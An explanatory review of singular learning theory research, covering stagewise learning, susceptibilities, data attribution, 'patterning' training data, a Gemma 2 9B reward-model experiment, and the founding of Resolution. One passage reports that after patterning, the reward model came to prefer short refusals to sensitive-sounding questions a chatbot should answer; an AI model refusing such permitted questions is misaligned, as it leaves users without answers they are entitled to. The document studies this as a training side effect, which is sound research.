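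*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends the argument to agents that learn from rewards. Its theorem replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, and shows that the LLC plays the same role in a suitably generalised posterior. In the experiment, an agent looked for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

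The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned a fixed route to the top-left region that passed through the cheese when possible, and only later did it head straight for the cheese wherever it was. Regret dropped sharply at each change while the LLC rose, as in the toy model. An agent whose training stopped early would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner.

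### How far the plan got

The researchers kept roughly to the schedule for the first two items. The toy model paper came out in October 2023 and the transformer paper in February 2024, about seven months after the plan. They then continued to study small language and regression models instead of moving on to vision and code. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC but not the singular fluctuation. Wang and colleagues could assign changes to particular heads, which is some evidence against the worry that every change would involve the whole network. Nobody measured what share of a network's structure the stages account for. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large changes, such as learning to use context, to show up in the LLC of a whole network.

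### Does any of this explain generalisation?

Kosoy valued SLT mainly as a possible explanation of generalisation. Joar Skalse disputed that explanation in a 2023 essay, *My criticism of singular learning theory*, partly because he thought it was circular. Networks seem to favour simple functions, and according to SLT, Bayesian learning favours solutions with low λ. But λ measures how much room a solution has in this particular model's parameter space, so calling low-λ solutions "simple" doesn't show that they are simple in any other sense.

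Lau and colleagues conceded the point. Their example was a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a huge random lookup table. At w = 0 the model is the lookup table, and small changes to w barely affect it. If the table is the right answer, the loss grows like w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. At w = 1 the model is the simple function, small changes to w affect it much more, and λ is 1/2. Because λ is smaller at w = 0, this model is biased towards the lookup table.

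They replied that nobody builds networks like this. A real network's parameters are more like a program's source code than a dial between two programs, so low λ might be associated with simplicity in a broader sense. That is plausible, but they offered it as a research direction, not a result.

Watanabe proved that in Bayesian learning the expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable error by about λ/n, so a lower λ means better generalisation from the same amount of data. It is still unexplained why the functions people want networks to learn should have low λ. Lau and colleagues also found that when they trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the LLC fell and accuracy on new images rose, even though most runs ended with almost no training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research,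 also says that the LLC can distinguish models with similar training losses but different training settings. These correlations are useful, but they don't answer Skalse's objection.

### The missing link to SGD

None of these experiments supplies the theoretical link from Bayesian learning to SGD that Kosoy had asked for. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* takes a more modest approach, treating Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training and testing the predictions it yields. By that standard the record is decent. Networks often move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and the LLC often detects the change. But the saddle-point account also predicts rising complexity, and neither account covers the stages in which complexity falls. Testing a prediction on which the two accounts disagree would be more useful than finding another example of complexity rising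 in steps.

The transformers in these studies are also small, with at most about 3 million parameters, and Murfet acknowledged in 2024 that the work's relevance to very large models was unclear. For larger models, interpreting the LLC curve may be harder than computing it. A large model may be learning many things at once, and the LLC of the whole network could stay level while some of them make it more complex and others make it simpler. Tracking the LLC of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one GPU, but later runs with fewer samples took about two hours on Google's TPU chips, and the computation needed seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

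## Where did the research and its founders go next?

By early 2025 the founders of Timaeus were more interested in which training data produces a network's structure than in when that structure changes. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argued for this new aim. Most of the research described below was on tools for pursuing it. These were first applied to a 3-million-parameter model, and in September 2026 to one with 9 billion parameters. By then three of the four founders had moved to a much larger organisation.

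### From transitions to training data

Developers align language models mostly by choosing their training data, such as examples of good behaviour or people's comparisons of answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this indirect programming, because the data affects behaviour only through a chain of causes. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the path that training takes, and the path determines which algorithms the finished network contains. The July 2023 plan had concentrated on the path, while the new programme covers all four stages, from data to algorithms.

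The safety argument is that two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere, so testing alone can't show that a model is safe. Even training data that specifies the right behaviour perfectly may not produce it. Suppose the intended behaviour is solution B from the earlier worked example, which is accurate but complex, and solution A is a shortcut that gets most cases right. With fewer than 647 examples, the posterior would put more weight on the shortcut.

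The argument depends on two assumptions: that SGD behaves like the posterior, and that the aligned solution is the more complex one. As evidence for the first, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the transformers that approached ridge regression before memorising their training rules. But ridge regression, the simpler solution, was the one that worked on new rules, so a bias towards simplicity can also help.

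They also considered the objection that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. They replied that tinkering worked for steam engines too, until engineers raised pressures and temperatures and people died in accidents. After that, they argued, thermodynamics became necessary. The comparison is a good argument that theory would help, but it doesn't show that the theory will arrive in time.

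The paper sets two goals: interpretability, or "learning to read" a network's structure, and patterning, or "learning to write" it by choosing the data.

### Measuring how a network responds to data

The main tool for reading is the susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted from physics in *Structural Inference*. A material's magnetic susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. In their version, a network replaces the material, and a small change in the training data, such as slightly more legal text, replaces the field.

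The estimate reuses the random walk that researchers use for the LLC. At each sampled setting w, they record two numbers. The first, φ(w), is how much the overall loss rises when only one attention head's weights move. The second, ΔL(w), is the loss on legal text minus the loss on the usual mix. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

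The walk visits settings in proportion to e^(−aL). If a fraction h of the data becomes legal text, the loss changes by hΔL, which multiplies each setting's weight by e^(−ahΔL). This shifts weight toward settings that are relatively good at legal text. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ rises. The covariance therefore predicts, without any retraining, how the posterior would respond to new data. Since the average of φ is closely related to the head's LLC, the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC would change.

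Researchers can also calculate it for a single token in its context. A negative value (after subtracting the average) means that changes to the head that hurt this prediction also tend to hurt the model overall, so the head presumably helps make the prediction. Baker and colleagues call this "expression" and the opposite case "suppression".

*Programs as Singularities* (2025), which studies Turing machines, uses the term structural Bayesianism for the idea that perturbing a network can reveal how it works inside. On this view, the posterior can distinguish between algorithms as well as between levels of accuracy. This remains a hypothesis for neural networks.

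Baker and colleagues tested the method on the small two-layer language model from the earlier experiments on stages. They made a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each token and a column for each head, and looked for its main patterns of variation. The second pattern linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit, although the method used no prior information about the circuit. The signal was faint. The second pattern accounted for 1.8% of the variation in one layer and 0.4% in the other, compared with 95% and 99% for the first.

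In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, connected each token to those with the most similar values, and found 510 groups with many connections inside and few leading out. The groups reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. An asterisk for multiplication fell in a different group from one that marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" fell together when they followed a subject.

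Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features found by sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break a network's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. About half the groups (259) had a match, although the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The groups also persisted in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 groups, fewer than one might expect. They suggested that sampling gets harder as models grow, and that larger models respond to more patterns, which makes the groups less distinct.

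This work examines a finished network, so it is no longer developmental interpretability in the original sense. Timaeus acknowledged in 2025 that one can use SLT for interpretability without studying development, though it still considered development central.

Susceptibilities describe the hypothetical response of a posterior around the current weights. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts this with how a network responds when training continues, and points out that the framework doesn't address whether the response is reproducible. The obvious way to check that is to retrain the network.

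### When an example matters

The research returned to development with work on influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example had more weight. The classical formula requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, but this matrix has no inverse in a degenerate landscape. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the formula with the covariance between two examples' losses over the same kind of random walk. The method matched the best classical ones in tests and scales to models with billions of parameters.

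Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used it to ask whether an example's influence changes during training. Suppose the posterior is partway through a transition, with a share p of its probability in the old phase and 1 − p in the new one. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has an extra term,

p(1 − p) × (change in i's loss between phases) × (change in j's loss between phases).

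The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the phases are evenly split, 0.09 when the split is 9 to 1, and zero before and after the transition. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for examples on which the two phases disagree, and it may change sign.

They checked this in a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then birds from mammals, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog at first helps the network with the sparrow, since both are animals, but hurts later, when the network must separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern. Removing an example for only a short period of training did the most damage when its measured influence was at its peak.

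This is good evidence that the timing of data matters, but weaker evidence for phase transitions of the posterior, because a separate theory already describes how linear networks learn in stages, and a modified version of the classical formula showed the same trend. Lee and colleagues also report that in language models, the influence of brackets and repeated sequences changes at the known developmental stages.

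### Choosing data to build a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran the measurement backwards. Put the susceptibilities in a table χ with a row for each property of the network and a column for each training example. A small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the properties by about

dμ = χ dh.

To get a desired change dμ, one solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many solutions exist. A standard operation called the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest one.

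In the 3-million-parameter model, Wang and Murfet used the pattern that Baker and colleagues had linked to the induction circuit. They multiplied the weight of the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a multiplier of 4, they formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. The result is useful because it shows that the susceptibilities picked out the right tokens, though it is unsurprising that a network doesn't learn a pattern when examples of it are given no weight in training.

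In their second, harder experiment, small transformers had to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, so a network could score perfectly on it either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. The researchers could tell which rule a network had learned by testing it on the omitted sequences. Networks trained on the original data got 31% of these right on average, because most of them had learned to count.

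Both rules have zero training loss, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise one rule's λ more than the other's, and generated more like them. In one set, the sequences were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding this set to the training data raised the λ of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned the counting rule.

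The other set was meant to make counting more complex. It raised the average score on the omitted sequences to 50%, as intended, but unexpectedly did so by lowering λ for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation. Even so, this is close to what the position paper had called for. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so the new data changed how the networks generalised without including any sequence on which the rules disagree.

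### Removing a bias from a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried the method on a practical problem with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, partly because they learn from the choices of people who tend to prefer such answers.

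The researchers trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs of answers. They tested it on the benchmark RM-Bench, which has three parts. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy part, the wrong answer is in the Hard part, and the styles match in the Normal part. The researchers measured how each training pair affected the loss on each part, then solved for a weight for each pair that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. They retrained the model with these weights, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights. A more detailed version set separate targets for five kinds of question.

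| Accuracy (%) | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the model became less biased but no more accurate overall. The clearest success was on chat questions, where accuracy went from 90.5% on Easy and 29.9% on Hard to about 66% on both. The treatment had almost no effect on code.

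Patterning also made the model worse at answering sensitive-sounding questions that a chatbot should answer. Its Easy accuracy, which measures this, fell from 96% to 52% because the model had started to prefer short refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard. This kind of diagnosis is easier because people can read the pairs whose weights have changed.

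Patterning takes a lot of compute. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each set of targets needs a full retraining. SteerRM suppresses formatting features while the model runs and requires no training. It has gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with a different reward model, compared with 14.2 for patterning. But patterning's weights can be reused in other models. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter model gained 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 in the 27-billion version, though only 2.8 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

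The results may also somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was a held-out test.

### Does the sampling work in large models?

All these tools depend on the random walk staying near the trained network. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that with standard settings on Pythia-1B, the walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull.

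Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know whether SLT's measurements agree with a circuit identified by other methods. They used interventions to find 26 of 144 components that the model uses to close brackets. Then they measured the landscape around every component at 154 points in training, this time allowing only changes that preserved the predictions.

In the finished model, ranking components by LLC gave much the same order as ranking them by importance, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in ordinary text, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a simple measure of curvature correlated with changes in importance (0.51), though largely because both followed a model-wide trend. Curvature also accounted for almost all of the LLC estimate within the permitted region. At one typical setting, the correction for everything else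 was 0.03%.

That is awkward for SLT, whose main appeal is that it captures what curvature misses, as in the earlier example of w⁴. But the evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, and the theory doesn't depend on the sampler. Patterning also has separate support, since retraining showed that the chosen data had roughly the intended effects, though it may work for reasons that have little to do with singularities. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that the relationship between their samples and the posterior is not well understood theoretically.

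### The promises of 2025

In a February 2025 review of its work, Timaeus said it had solved the main problems of scaling to billions of parameters, and it set targets for the year. Its scientific work stayed on schedule, and the first susceptibility paper and the theoretical work on Turing machines both came out in April.

Timaeus also planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. The largest applications that Ji and colleagues listed in November 2026 were Urdshals and colleagues' work on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and the work on the 9-billion-parameter reward model. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma isn't included here because the researchers took no measurements on it.

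The most ambitious goal was to show concrete safety improvements in current frontier models within 6 to 12 months. In January 2026, near the end of that period, Gordon and colleagues wrote that susceptibility analysis had not yet been demonstrated at frontier scale. The reward model result, which came eight months later, concerned a bias towards long answers and used a fairly small open model from 2024. Wang and colleagues present such biases as a test case for alignment, because if developers can't control them, they have little reason to expect to control anything more serious.

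Two projects with the UK AI Security Institute were also due by April 2025. One was on whether researchers could use SLT to tell if a model does well on an evaluation because it has memorised the answers or because it can generalise. The other was on how far a model can be compressed, which matters for security because a smaller file is easier to steal. Urdshals and colleagues have since written a paper on compression.

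### From Timaeus to Resolution

By February 2025 Timaeus had grown from its four founders and about $145,000 to eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden co-founded a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Their co-founders were Marco Cozzi of Timaeus and three people from the UK institute: chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. More researchers from both organisations were to join them. Gietelink Oldenziel, who still gave Timaeus as one of his affiliations in the 2025 position paper, is not listed as a founder.

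Resolution has a large base in Berkeley and aims for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. The full grant is 64 times Timaeus's 2025 funding, though it presumably has to last longer than a year. It took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers and computing, including AI systems that do much of the research, and to pass a small part on to others.

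The founders want reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe. They don't know of any single approach likely to provide them, so they are funding several and say that all of them could fail. These include SLT, game theory and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, for instance by having two of them debate. Resolution intends to publish openly after checking whether results could be misused, which is a more definite plan for dealing with misuse than Timaeus gave when it started.

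The founders say SLT "might give us the knobs", meaning when and how to intervene in training, but not the settings. They hope that scalable oversight can supply those by specifying what behaviour to aim for. With the reward model, for example, the researchers used susceptibilities to find which training pairs to reweight, but people had to choose the targets, and the first set of targets they analysed in detail led the model to prefer refusals.
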